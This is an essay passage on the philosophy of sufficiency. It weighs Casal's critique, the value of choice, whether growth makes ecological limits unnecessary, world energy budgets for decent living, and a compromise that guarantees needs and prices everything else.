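In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Casal divides the moral idea of sufficiency into two theses. The positive thesis is that it matters that people live above some threshold, and the negative thesis is that once they do, certain further demands, such as equality, no longer apply. She accepts the first thesis but rejects the second. According to Farrelly's summary in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), she concludes that sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority for the worse off but cannot replace them.

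Suppose again that robots do all the work, and that a tax leaves the owners with 900 and the former workers with 100. If the workers' needs cost 80, they all have enough, and under the negative thesis the division is not unfair. Now the country needs a flood wall that costs 20. Charging the workers would leave them with exactly enough, so the negative thesis implies that this is no worse than charging the owners, which hardly anyone would accept. Nielsen argues in *What is Wrong with Sufficiency?* that no existing version of the theory has a plausible answer to cases like this, where people above the threshold have to share a burden.

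Some philosophers have given up the negative thesis. Timmer (2021) describes a "shift thesis", on which reasons to help people change, but do not disappear, once those people have enough. A defender of sufficiency could then support charging the owners for the flood wall and still hold that hunger matters far more than any gap between comfortable people. This is a much better view, though it lacks the simplicity that made Frankfurt's attractive.

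Inequality above the threshold can also push people back below it. The owners could use their 900 to buy up land, or to pay for election campaigns against the tax that supports everyone else. So even someone who cares only about the minimum may want a limit at the top. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* considers whether people who hold the moral view should accept such limits in general.

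### The value of choosing

Two people may eat the same lentil soup, one because she likes it and the other because the canteen serves nothing else. Both have what they need, but only the first chose her meal. A critic of sufficiency can argue that this difference matters in itself, and that a world of identical 60 m² flats would be a poor one even if every flat were warm.

Choice also has practical value, because people usually know their own tastes better than whoever provides for them. Joel Waldfogel (1993) asked American students what their Christmas gifts were worth to them and found that the gifts lost between a tenth and a third of their value because someone else had picked them. Most of the givers were friends and relatives, so a ministry would probably do worse. This supports giving people money, as Musk and Widerquist both propose, instead of a fixed basket of goods.

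The argument is weaker for medicine. If everyone received the same cheque for health care, a healthy man could spend his on a holiday while a woman with kidney failure could not pay for dialysis. Insurance or a public service works better because it gives more to people who are ill. Both can still let patients choose their doctor and decide whether to have treatment.

### Whether growth makes limits unnecessary

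Andreessen and other optimists think it is a mistake to assume an ecological limit. They see no reason to ration clean energy if fusion and solar power make it almost free, and they think growth would pay for the needs of the poor. They can point out that past growth paid to develop the efficient buildings, phones and solar panels that the decent-living estimates rely on. If the world economy had stopped growing in 1980, those estimates would be far higher. Hickel and Sullivan partly agree, since they want to spend some of the surplus on new technology.

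Some countries have also grown while polluting less. Britain's own carbon emissions have roughly halved since 1990, although its economy is much larger. The fall is smaller if one includes emissions from making its imports, and worldwide emissions have not yet fallen in the same way. Rao, who also worked on the energy estimate, says in a press release from IIASA (2020), an Austrian research institute, that ending poverty is no obstacle to a stable climate, but that "the pursuit of unmitigated affluence" is.

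Even clean energy has a limit on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 19 terawatts, while the planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Using fusion to increase energy use a hundredfold would add heat equal to about 1.6% of that sunlight and warm the planet by roughly 1°C. A thousandfold increase would warm it by about 10°C. Solar power adds much less heat, and Musk would move the heaviest users into space. Keeping people's flats warm would not bring energy use near this limit, but raising output on Earth by several orders of magnitude could.

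Growth does not guarantee that people's needs come first. Hickel and Sullivan note that 4.7 million people in Britain lack secure access to nutritious food. They also claim that extreme poverty in China rose from an average of 5.6% in the 1980s to a peak of 68% during the market reforms of the 1990s, because the prices of necessities rose faster than incomes. This is hard to believe, since the share of Chinese children with stunted growth fell by nearly half in the same decade. Prices may have been low in the 1980s partly because the state rationed what people could buy. The British figure is more persuasive, because Britain clearly could feed everyone.

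### Guaranteeing needs and pricing the rest

The arguments on both sides suggest a compromise. A society could guarantee everyone's needs and leave everything else to choice and price, so nobody would have to decide whether a facelift or a castle is a worthy desire. The guarantee would cover surgery for the man with the burned face, but he would pay for a straighter nose himself. A patient with body dysmorphic disorder would get therapy. Every family in the coastal town would have a decent home, and those who most wanted a sea view could bid for one.

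How much would be left for people to use as they choose depends on the size of the guarantee and on whether the society also accepts an ecological limit. The world used 418 EJ of energy in 2019. The table shows how much energy would be left after meeting everyone's needs, both at that level of use and under a cap that halved it to 209 EJ.

| What everyone is guaranteed | Energy required | Left with no cut | Left if a cap halves the total |
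|---|---|---|---|
| Decent living, with the most efficient technology | 125 EJ | 293 EJ | 84 EJ |
| Decent living, with technology in wide use | 183 EJ | 235 EJ | 26 EJ |
| A more generous basket, with less advanced technology | Almost 400 EJ | About 20 EJ | None |

The last row is for nearly 10 billion people and the others for 8.5 billion. The combined position gives people a great deal of freedom in the first row, but in the last row the guarantee takes up almost everything even without a cap. Better technology matters more to the compromise than either side tends to admit, because it lets a society provide generously for needs and still have room for wants. If AI made clean energy plentiful, the cap could also rise.

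Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, gives another reason the guarantee could absorb everything. He imagines a society that can either relieve the severe pain of a few people or give one chocolate each to a very large number of rich people. Someone who thinks that no number of chocolates can outweigh the pain must give no weight to small pleasures for people who are well off, at least beyond some number of them. Rare diseases and freak accidents will always leave someone below the threshold, so a society that put such people first without exception would spend all its spare money on harder and harder cases, and nobody would ever have more than the minimum.

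Governments limit how much they spend on each need. For many years, the body that advises England's health service generally recommended new treatments only if they cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of good health. This rule denies some people treatment that would help them, but without a limit, the guarantee could require endless spending. AI could make many hard cases cheap to treat, which would allow a much more generous rule.

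Prices also cause problems. Casal's objection applies again wherever a few owners can outbid everyone else for sea views, though taxes on land and large fortunes would make the bidding fairer. Bidding for luxuries can also divert resources from the guarantee, as when surgeons leave public hospitals for cosmetic clinics. Robot surgeons would solve that problem, but robots can't stop luxury buyers from competing for building land, so the society would have to set some aside for ordinary homes.

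The hardest cases arise when someone needs one particular thing. The guarantee would give an elderly widow a home, but she has lived on the same street for fifty years, all her friends are there, and a newcomer will pay a fortune for her plot. Any warm flat would give her shelter, but if she needs company, perhaps only this house will do. A land tax could force her out, though a kinder version would let her stay and collect the tax from her estate.
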